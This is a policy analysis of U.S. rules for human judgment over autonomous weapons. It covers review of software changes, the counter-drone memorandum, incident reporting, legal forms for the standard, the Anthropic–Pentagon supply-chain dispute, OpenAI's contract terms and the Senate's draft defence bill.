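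Congress has since required more disclosure. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence secretary to give the congressional defence committees a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, refused, exempted by waiver or begun to review (AGORA, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*). The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends in 2029. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex (DefenseScoop, 2024). The law requires the secretary to send the reports to the committees, but not to publish them.

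The next year's act added legal reviews to these lists. It also requires the secretary to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes these duties but no findings from a report, although it was updated three months after the first yearly report was due. It says senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

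Even a complete report would omit weapons that officials had classified as exempt and changes they had judged too small to review. Acquisition rules must already require a written record of each decision that an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding, so the department could add a count of these decisions with little effort. If it approved three weapons and exempted 60, Congress would know to ask about the exemptions.

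### Too many changes for one panel

Senior review suits weapons that stay the same for years. A hypothetical military with 40 autonomous weapon systems, each receiving a software update every month, would make 480 changes a year. A panel that met twice a month and reviewed one change per meeting would need 20 years to review them all. To keep up, it would have to review 20 changes per meeting, which would leave 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour meeting.

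One remedy is to approve classes of weapons. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) did something similar when it exempted the two smallest groups of drones (up to 55 pounds), with few exceptions, from requirements for airworthiness and for material release, the check that equipment is ready to issue to troops. Weight is a sensible basis for an airworthiness rule because a light drone does less damage when it falls, but it is a poor basis for reviewing human judgment because a light drone with bad recognition software can pick the wrong lorry as easily as a heavy one. A better class would be "operator-supervised guns that attack small uncrewed drones over a fenced base". But two guns in that class could run different software, so each would need its own test results.

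Delegation by risk would save more of the panel's time. The services might decide 400 low-risk changes themselves, a standing group of specialists might take 60, and the senior panel would hear the other 20, leaving it four places for new weapons. A service eager for an update might grade a riskier change of its own as low-risk, so an independent team could check 40 of the 400 at random. If one in ten had the wrong grade, the team would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

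The third option is to return a weapon to the panel only after a material change. This is the most logical option, because reviewers don't need to repeat their work while their old evidence still holds. But somebody has to sort the changes, and even a good sorter will send the panel too many. Suppose 24 of the 480 changes are material. If the sorter recognizes 90 per cent of them and wrongly refers 5 per cent of the other 456, the panel will receive about 22 material changes and 23 harmless ones. That is nearly twice what it can hear, and two or three material changes a year will still go unreviewed.

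The three methods work best together. Officials can approve a narrow class with stated conditions, the specialists can handle doubtful changes, and the panel can hear the material changes that raise the most serious questions. The panel will probably need to meet more often, but 48 hearings a year would be a modest workload for a force with 40 such weapons.

### What counts as a material change

The 2023 directive requires a new senior review when a weapon or its intended use differs "substantially" from what the panel approved. It doesn't define "substantially", and a change qualifies only if it takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. A panel that approves a drone for "enemy vehicles in all terrain" will review it again much less often than one that approves it for rocket launchers in the desert.

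The directive's grounds for a new review also don't include increases in the number of weapons or in how many each operator watches. Officials could argue that nothing has changed if a force grows from 10 drones to 1,000 with the same software and targets, or if each operator goes from watching four drones to 40. The table shows how a redraft could fill these gaps, using invented thresholds.

| What changes | Material | Not material |
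|---|---|---|
| Software | More than 1 per cent of answers on a fixed library of test cases differ from those of the last approved version | A clearer battery display |
| Target type | Any new type, such as lorries as well as launchers | Removal of a type |
| Environment | A move from desert to a town, or an enemy decoy that testers never tried | A move to a similar desert with no more civilians |
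| Number of weapons | More than twice the approved number in one operation | Replacement of lost drones |
| Number per operator | Any rise above the number that testers tried | Fewer drones for each operator |

Small updates can add up. If each monthly update changes the weapon's answers in 0.6 per cent of cases, none reaches the 1 per cent threshold when compared with the previous month's version. After a year, the answers could differ in 7.2 per cent of cases if the changes do not overlap. If each update were instead compared with the last approved version, the total change would cross the threshold in the second month.

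A percentage can also hide a serious error. The 12 changed answers out of 3,000 in the earlier testing example are only 0.4 per cent, but every one could be a new mistake about a school bus. Any new mistake about a protected person or object should count as material, however rare it is. A drafter could write:

A change is material if it could make earlier tests or approvals unreliable, even if nobody has altered the weapon. Officials must compare each new version with the last one reviewers approved and include changes in the number of weapons and in the number each operator supervises.

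The words "even if nobody has altered the weapon" apply when the enemy introduces a new decoy or a town fills with refugees. Reviewers can examine urgent fixes after they are installed. If engineers discover that a drone attacks ambulances, units should install the correction that day. The same procedure could apply to any fix that only narrows what a weapon may attack, except on defensive weapons, because the people a gun protects could die if it holds fire too often.

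### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 tries to speed up reviews by telling officials to reuse test results, setting deadlines and limiting repeated reviews. According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Every obstacle to approval must have an owner, a timeline and a route to higher officials. If an applicant has no answer after 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.

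ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must also rely on relevant approvals that other services and federal agencies have already given. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a shared repository of hazard assessments and approved safety measures that will help them. JIATF-401, the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, will run the repository.

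Much of this design is sound. Deadlines and named owners keep reviews from stalling for months, and a second service learns little by repeating the same safety review. Counter-drone weapons are a sensible place to start because their targets usually have nobody aboard and a late decision can leave a base undefended. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review as operator-supervised defences or jammers, which makes the safety and legal reviews more important because no senior panel would catch problems missed there.

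The announcement does not define a material change, and its wording could be read to exclude increases in existing risks. Stray rounds from ten guns around a base might land in a nearby village once a year. With thirty guns, this would happen about three times as often, but an official could call it an increase in an existing risk rather than a new one. The phrase "creates or increases a risk" would be better because it covers both cases.

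The memorandum also makes refusal harder than approval. An official who refuses a request must send the task force a signed explanation, and must treat delay as an operational risk. The announcement mentions no similar requirement for approvals. Counting delay as a risk is fair, since a base that waits a month for a gun may suffer an attack the gun would have stopped. But an official who has to justify only refusals will tend to approve. Approvals should carry a signed reason too, even if it is two sentences long.

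Meeting the deadline requires enough lawyers. If each legal review takes three working days, the 480 changes in the earlier example would take 1,440 days of work, enough to occupy between six and seven lawyers working 220 days a year. Three lawyers could meet the deadline only by spending less than a day and a half on each review. The 10-day period starts when the lawyers have the necessary information, so they can still ask for missing test results. Publishing how often they do so would be a useful check.

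Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under the corrected copy, dated 5 November, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes, along with a line saying this lawyer would help coordinate a "fielding review". Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser.

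The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. Deleting the line does not abolish any review that another rule requires, and the department may only have corrected a job title or reporting chain. Still, the lawyer who now forwards the reviews works for the organization whose purpose is to field counter-drone equipment quickly. Forwarding a finished opinion does not give that lawyer the power to rewrite it, but the text should still let any reviewing lawyer write directly to the general counsel.

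### What the Autonomous Warfare Command could change

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring buyers and users of drones even closer together. Hegseth announced on 30 September that it would have "service-like authorities" and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Operators would work with private companies to adapt quickly, and more decisions and money would move towards front-line units.

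The command's target date is 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that its planners intend to discuss its proposed acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December 2026, but that they also wrote in their November memo that the secretary "can delegate available authorities" if no legislation comes. Some of the change could therefore happen without a new law.

This could improve weapons considerably. An operator who sees a drone mistake haystacks for tanks could tell an engineer the same afternoon, and one headquarters could warn every other unit. But reviewers would also have more changes to check, 2,080 a year if the 40 systems were updated weekly. If the command wrote the requirement, bought the drone, ran the tests and then used it, nobody in the command would have a strong reason to stop a popular weapon.

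The present directive does not quite fit such a body. It makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and legally reviewing weapons and for submitting them for senior review, but it does not list the new command. As a combatant command, the new body would still have to use weapons within their approvals, but a redraft should also name it as a developer. The redraft should also define when a front-line experiment becomes fielding. If a unit takes ten drones with new software to the front to try them out and one attacks an enemy position, that attack is operational use and should happen only after the fielding review.

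### Records and near misses after fielding

The 2023 directive requires monitoring and further tests after a weapon enters service, but it does not require units to report near misses and does not name anyone who can suspend an approval.

Records of an attack have to be stored where they will survive it, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, and jamming may cut off its last pictures. The launch station should therefore store the software version, the operating limits and everything the drone transmitted, while a supervised gun can keep its own log. MeriTalk reports that under the Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction, developers' records of their AI models and data already go into a "comprehensive software evidence package". Investigators could link each attack to that package if the attack record and the package carry the same version number. They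 also need a copy of these records that neither the unit nor the manufacturer can alter.

Near misses usually outnumber disasters, so they give earlier warning. Suppose a new software version proposes ten wrong targets in a month and crews refuse nine. If crews report near misses as well as actual harm, the review office has ten cases to study instead of one, and may notice that all ten involve vehicles with snow on the roof. The definition of a near miss should include wrong proposals that a crew refused, attacks that somebody stopped in time, and weapons that left their area without hurting anyone.

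People will report their own mistakes only if they don't expect to be punished. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to take away their licences. A military version could give the same protection to people who report honest mistakes, but not to those who deliberately attack civilians or falsify records. The incident repository in the Senate committee's bill could use a similar design.

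Collecting reports achieves little if nobody can act on them. After the first Patriot shoot-down in 2003, switching off every Patriot would have exposed troops to Iraqi missiles. A narrower measure, such as suspending fire only at targets classified as radar-homing missiles, would not have prevented the second shoot-down, because Patriot misclassified that jet as a different type of missile. An investigator needs the power to start with a narrow suspension and widen it as evidence arrives.

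A redraft could provide: "The head of the incident office may suspend any software version, mode or target type in all units for 72 hours. The senior reviewers must then extend, change or lift the suspension and give written reasons." A commander under attack could keep using a suspended defence if she judged that stopping was more dangerous than continuing, but she would have to record that decision and report it within a day.

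Approvals could also expire automatically, which would force someone to look at the record even when no one has complained. But renewing all 40 weapons every two years would take up 20 of the panel's 24 hearings a year. The specialists could renew weapons with complete records and no serious incidents, and leave the others to the panel.

### Independence from the buyer

One of the three officials who approve fielding is the department's acquisition chief, who knows the weapon well but is also responsible for getting it delivered. The other two can refuse approval, which helps, but the head of operational testing has only a representative in the working group. Giving the test office a vote would be a simple improvement, if it still has the staff to use it.

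Counter-drone work has the same problem at a lower level. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives the director of JIATF-401 responsibility for counter-drone systems under the manager of the whole unmanned portfolio, so the task force helps steer purchases while also storing the hazard assessments and receiving the explanations for refusals. The task force is a good place to keep shared data, but it should not house the only person who can suspend a weapon, because a suspension would count against the programme its director is supposed to deliver.

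The incident office should be outside the portfolio and the new command, with a budget that neither controls. Its staff will know less about the weapon than the buyer's engineers do, so the engineers should help find the fault, but they shouldn't decide when the weapon is safe to use again.

The need for secrecy is a fair objection to publishing incident reports, since an enemy who read that snow confuses a drone could paint roofs white. But secrecy can also keep warnings from other American units, and Marines could die from a fault the Army had already found. Full reports can go to every unit with the weapon and to cleared congressional staff. The public could get yearly counts of reviews, refusals, exemptions, waivers, incidents and suspensions, which would give an enemy very little help in fooling a particular weapon.

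Delay is a harder objection to answer, because troops go without a useful weapon while it is under review. Review after fielding can shorten that delay. If reviewers know that they will see the logs and can withdraw a weapon quickly, they can approve 20 drones for a small area after a short review and allow more if the records are good. Without the logs and the power to withdraw a weapon, they have to find every serious fault before the first drone is fielded, or accept that they will learn of the faults they missed from news reports.

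## Choosing the legal form and the rules for changing it

A drafter has to put each condition proposed so far, from the five-minute review to the 90-day waiver, into a document, and the type of document determines who can later remove the condition.

| | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it | Who learns of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department directive | The defense secretary or the deputy | Days to months | Superiors inside the department | Mostly insiders |
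| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | About a year, in the annual defence act | Congress, through money and hearings, and courts only rarely | Congress, if the statute requires reports |
| Supplier's contract | The department and the supplier together, though the department can end it alone | Days to months | The two parties | The supplier, if it can see how the department uses its product |
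| Treaty | The states that joined it, any of which can leave | Often decades | Other governments, mainly by protest | Outside investigators, if evidence survives |

### Four places to put the standard

A directive is the easiest legal form to keep current. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved the new rules on AI-written software on 31 August 2026, and they took effect eight days later, MeriTalk reports. The department could correct a badly chosen review time just as quickly, but it could also remove one that works.

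Outsiders can seldom enforce an internal policy like this directive in court. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum ordering the rewrite, creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. If the reissued directive dropped the human-judgment standard, the family of someone killed in a strike could not use the memorandum to challenge the change. The disclaimer does not cancel rights under other laws, so a supplier that loses its contracts can still sue under a statute or the Constitution.

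A statute is harder to undo because a new defense secretary cannot repeal it, but it is also harder to pass. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the fiscal year 2027 defense act as facing an "uncertain and politically complicated future" in mid-November. Democrats won both houses that month, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate committee's human-judgment language, is in line to chair that committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

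Writing a rule into law does not guarantee that a judge will apply it to an attack. In 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the US government linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the case because judges would have had to second-guess the president's decision to strike. A precise statute would give a court a clearer standard to apply, but Congress would also have to specify who may sue.

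Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues for the Council on Foreign Relations that Congress should put the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. That would make the revision harder to undo, whether it is good or bad, so Congress should read the text before promising to adopt it. In the same publication, Michael Horowitz reports mounting concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. Congress can respond by withholding money, but to do so it needs to know what the Pentagon is doing.

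Unlike the other legal forms, a treaty would also bind other countries. But the United States joined the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009, with a reservation that allows it to use such weapons near civilians if it judges that they would cause less harm than the alternatives. A state can leave the protocol's parent convention on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. This helps prevent states from abandoning a rule just when it begins to matter. However, the standard cannot be put in a treaty yet, because no new text is due from the Geneva talks before 2028.

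### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 already requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09, and to describe the change and the reasons for it. If Hegseth issued the update on the last permitted day, 3 September 2026, the notice was due by 3 October. The committees may therefore know whether the directive has been reissued, even though the public does not.

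A redraft could fix weaknesses in the notification duty. Because the notice comes after the change, forces may operate under a looser rule for a month before Congress receives the notice. The law does not require publication. It also covers only the directive, so it would not have applied to the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without an announcement, or to instructions to reviewers in a memo to read "appropriate" more generously. Later acts added yearly lists of approved weapons and notices of waivers, but those concern particular weapons, not the wording of the rule.

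Congress can also ask suppliers what they know, but an executive order of 20 November 2026 directs federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarizes the order beside its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If a supplier's engineer knows that a unit has been using a model outside its approved role, Congress may still find out by asking, but the administration will learn of the question first and may block part of the reply.

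### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to hold the military to a stricter limit than the directive sets. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to its later court petition, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted from September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require all AI vendors to accept "any lawful use".

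Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" unrestricted access. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* adds that he accepted that the military makes operational decisions, described the two exceptions as high-level areas of use, and argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed about who should decide, since neither described a planned use that the limits would have stopped, although a department can change its intentions without telling its supplier.

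On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The radio station WFMD reports that he had vowed never to let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. In early March he issued two designations under two procurement laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

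The two cases went in opposite directions. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March, as Parloff recounts for Lawfare, a legal publication. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security.

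The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges compared one company's "relatively contained" financial harm with judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, because the law it was applying did not depend on whether anyone had a bad motive.

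Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News story. Her distinction is sensible because a supplier that announces a limit before signing, unlike one that hides a switch in the product, has given the buyer a chance to go elsewhere. The majority replies that a company able to encode announced limits can also encode new ones, which the buyer may discover in combat.

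The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Claude across the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. That prediction rests on a small sample of three major rulings in the executive's favour that the full court had reversed since 2018.

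Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, repeated on television that day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic says remained.

Neither court had to decide how much human judgment an attack requires. If Anthropic wins everything it asked for, the government will have to lift a penalty, but the Pentagon can still buy a model from a company that objects to fewer uses. Anthropic's ban was also stricter than the 2023 directive, which permits autonomous weapons after senior review. If a military relied on suppliers to set its limits, drones running Claude could be subject to different rules from drones running a competitor's model.

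### What OpenAI's contract protects

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Anthropic talks collapsed, and published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under these terms, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On testing before deployment, the excerpts cite Directive 3000.09 and give its date, 25 January 2023.

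The date matters because lawyers distinguish between a reference to a text as it stood on a given day and a reference to the text as later revised. Suppose the reissued directive dropped operational tests for semi-autonomous weapons. A contract that incorporates the 2023 version would still require them, but one that requires compliance with "Department policy" would arguably follow the new version. OpenAI's excerpts contain both kinds of reference. The company has said that the agreement ties the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change. This helps show what one party intended, but the clause on human control has no date, and the government could read it differently.

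Freezing the old text would also preserve its gaps. The 2023 directive requires designs that *allow* appropriate human judgment, but it does not require human control over each attack. If senior officials approved a weapon that selects its own targets, the Pentagon could argue that no policy "requires human control" in that case and that OpenAI's restriction therefore does not apply. The contract adds little protection in such a case, even if nobody rewrites the directive.

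Enforcement depends on OpenAI noticing a breach and being willing to act. It has said that it will run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and cleared staff, which should let it see more than a company that hands over a copy. It has also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But the two parties can agree to amend those terms, and no one harmed by an attack is a party. A supplier that wanted firmer protection could ask for this sentence:

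"The 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies to every use of this model, and a later version applies only where it is stricter."

That would stop a looser directive from automatically loosening the contract. The Pentagon might reasonably refuse, since it would have to apply different versions of the directive to different suppliers, depending on when each contract was signed. A statute would avoid that problem by covering every supplier.

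### NSPM-11 on ending contracts and disabling systems

Trump responded to the Anthropic dispute with two clauses about suppliers in his June memorandum. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which they are subcontractors.

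They can end a contract for default or for convenience. In a termination for default, the government treats the supplier as having broken the contract and may charge it for a replacement. In a termination for convenience, the government alleges no fault and pays for work already done. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one within 30 days to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the likely reason for the exceptions is that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model valued for finding weaknesses in software.

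The military case for the first clause is that if software guides a convoy's air defences and the supplier switches it off during an attack, soldiers may die, whatever the supplier's reasons. Even if the supplier never does this, a commander can't be sure it won't. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

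There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and the members of Congress who fund a war, but not a software company's board. The same power that lets one board forbid autonomous weapons it considers too dangerous would let another forbid a defensive weapon because a large customer dislikes it.

Critics reply that the clauses remove an outside check just as the government is rewriting its own checks. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The supplier may be the first to discover a fault, because it sees the same model fail for other customers. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving only "lip service" to constitutional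 rights. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

The argument for reliability is convincing once forces depend on a system, but it is a weak reason to punish a company for refusing a use before it signs a contract, when the Pentagon can still buy something else. The Pentagon had an ordinary way to end its dealings with Anthropic, as the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment observes, but it chose a rarely used security law instead. The democratic argument is also strongest when an elected body has set the limit. "Any lawful use" leaves companies to rely on legal limits, and for human judgment over force, those limits are mostly in a directive that one official can rewrite.

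The clauses' effect will depend on wording that officials have yet to negotiate. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration must carry out the policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see what it "looks like in a clause". One version could be:

"Before signing, the supplier must list the uses it does not support. It must get the department's written approval before adding to that list during the contract or disabling a system in use. If the supplier reports a dangerous fault, a named official must decide within 24 hours whether to suspend the affected function, and must record the reasons."

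This gives commanders a product that will not change without warning, and it gives a worried supplier someone who must respond to its concerns. It would not satisfy a company that learns halfway through a contract that the department is using its model in a way the company finds intolerable. The company could decline to renew but would have to keep supplying the model until the contract ended.

### Rules for changing the standard

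A standard can become outdated if nobody revises it, and revisions can weaken it without outsiders noticing. A rule that prevents one of these problems may do nothing to prevent the other.

The yearly review that Trump ordered mainly shortens the wait before problems are reviewed. If problems appear at random through the year, they will wait six months on average, compared with five years under a ten-year cycle. But officials can complete a review by deciding that nothing needs to change, and they can also use each review to loosen the text. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish what they decide. A short public statement after each review, even one reporting no change, would at least show that it took place.

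An *expiry date* puts more pressure on officials, because the text ends unless someone renews it. But if the whole directive lapsed, its limits would lapse too, and an official who disliked them would only have to wait. The department reissued the 2012 directive about two months after its ten-year lifespan ended, so the date seems to have prompted a revision without ending the rule. A safer design would have permissions expire while limits stay in force. For example, if the department lowered the minimum review time from five minutes to two, the minimum would return to five after two years unless officials renewed the lower figure. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum already provides for time-limited approvals, ExecutiveGov reports.

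*Published reasons* help with both risks. Suppose the department explains that it cut the review time because a new display lets reviewers catch as many planted errors in two minutes as they used to catch in five. When it replaces the display three years later, anyone who reads the explanation can see that the shorter review time needs another trial. The Pentagon's correction of the counter-drone memorandum, which it did not immediately explain, is an example of what to avoid. Some reasons will have to be secret because they would reveal how to fool a weapon, but the department could still announce that it had loosened a limit and send the full explanation to the committees.

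*Notice before a limit is loosened* is the best protection against a change that goes unseen. The committees would be told 30 days before the change, instead of up to 30 days after it as the present rule allows. Notice gives Congress no veto, and 30 days is too short to pass a law, but it is long enough for members to ask for reasons, testers to object and appropriators to threaten to withhold funds. Notice does not keep the text current, and the delay may discourage useful changes. Changes that only tighten a limit should therefore take effect at once. In an emergency, the secretary could loosen a limit immediately for one named operation, provided that the committees were told within two days and the change ended with the operation.

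Officials would need a way to tell whether a change loosens or tightens the standard. The simplest test is whether the new text permits anything that the old one forbade. Suppose they raise the minimum review from five minutes to six but let each reviewer decide on nine targets an hour instead of seven. Although the minimum review is longer, reviewers handling the maximum number of targets would have to spend at least 54 minutes of every hour on reviews instead of 35, leaving almost no time for anything else. The department would have to give notice of this change because it permits a reviewer to decide on an eighth and a ninth target each hour.

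Putting the thresholds in an annex is the best way to keep the standard up to date. The main text would require a minimum review time, a cap on simultaneous engagements and a tested error rate, and the annex would set the figures. A named official could then tighten a figure within days of a new trial, or loosen it after the notice period, without reopening the debate over whether to require a minimum review time at all.

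An annex is also the easiest place to weaken a standard gradually. If officials cut the five-minute minimum by 10 per cent at each yearly review, it will fall below two and a half minutes at the seventh (5 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 2.4), though no single cut will have looked important. The main text can prevent this by setting a floor for the annex, such as two minutes for any target near civilians. The annex should also be part of the directive, because the department could argue that its duty to notify Congress of changes to the directive does not cover a separate document. The committees should be able to read the whole annex, including any classified figures.

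None of the five rules is enough alone, but they fit together in a short provision:

"The secretary must review this directive every year and publish the outcome. A change that permits anything the earlier text forbade takes effect 30 days after the secretary has published it with reasons and notified the congressional defence committees. The change expires after two years, and the earlier limit returns, unless the secretary repeats those steps. The annex is part of this directive, and its figures may not be lower than the minimums in the main text."

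The rule would need one sentence for the emergency exception and another for changes whose details are secret. Without the second, the department would have to either break the requirement to publish changes or help an enemy by following it.

If this provision appeared only in the directive, a secretary could delete it and loosen the standard the same day, without 30 days' notice. Congress should therefore put the provision in statute, along with the duty to exercise human judgment and the floors, and leave the figures above those floors to the annex. If a trial supported a shorter review time, the department could then adopt it after 30 days' notice, but it would need a new law to stop giving that notice.

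## Judging the texts now proposed

Congress has started drafting a less demanding statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The draft does better than the 2023 directive on some of the four tests, mainly because it requires records of how targets were chosen. It is weakest on what happens when one person supervises many more weapons.

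### The Senate committee's draft

The draft applies the phrase to more than weapons. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This rule would cover much of the targeting software that the 2023 directive leaves out. Existing law covers only part of this software. The act for fiscal year 2026 orders assessments of "major" AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). A target-ranking tool with 40 users falls outside that definition, but the Senate draft would apply if planners used it to prepare an attack. However, "incorporation" is vague, so one approval after a week of automated planning might satisfy the requirement.

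The draft also shifts the requirement from design to conduct. The 2023 directive's main rule requires designs that *allow* appropriate judgment, while the committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it, the Arms Control Association reports. If a crew approved every target without reading the details available on its screens, the design would comply with the directive, but the crew's conduct could breach the Senate text. An inspector would still have to show that the crew's judgment fell below an "appropriate" level, and the draft leaves that word as vague as before.

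Systems must also let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The same wording appears in a bill that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced on 4 June. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly added a provision to the defence bill. The committee took most of the provision's text from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and a substantial part from Kelly's bill.

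Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the phrase as a person's ability to "exercise informed human agency", which means being able to understand the setting, supervise or stop the weapon, and make sure its use is lawful. This is more informative than the directive, which doesn't define the phrase, but an officer could meet the bill's definition without ever using that ability.

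The requirement that operators be able to supervise a system could be the biggest change. Read literally, it would rule out a drone that hunts radars for hours with its radio switched off, which the directive allows after senior review. But Kelly's version applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a drone without a radio and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design. Another section of his bill covers how to certify weapons that attack "without human supervision". The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee draft doesn't mention these qualifiers. If the final act includes them, supervision will be optional for weapons designed to operate without it.

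The committee also requires a way to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A ship's crew can switch a malfunctioning gun to manual and aim it themselves, but nobody can take manual control of a drone after jamming has cut its radio link. For drones, the manual-control clause should require a safe default instead.

Two other clauses mostly restate existing duties. They call for controls that trained operators can understand, which the 2023 directive already requires, and for "adequate" monitoring data, which replaces one undefined amount with another. They also require weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, as weapons already must.

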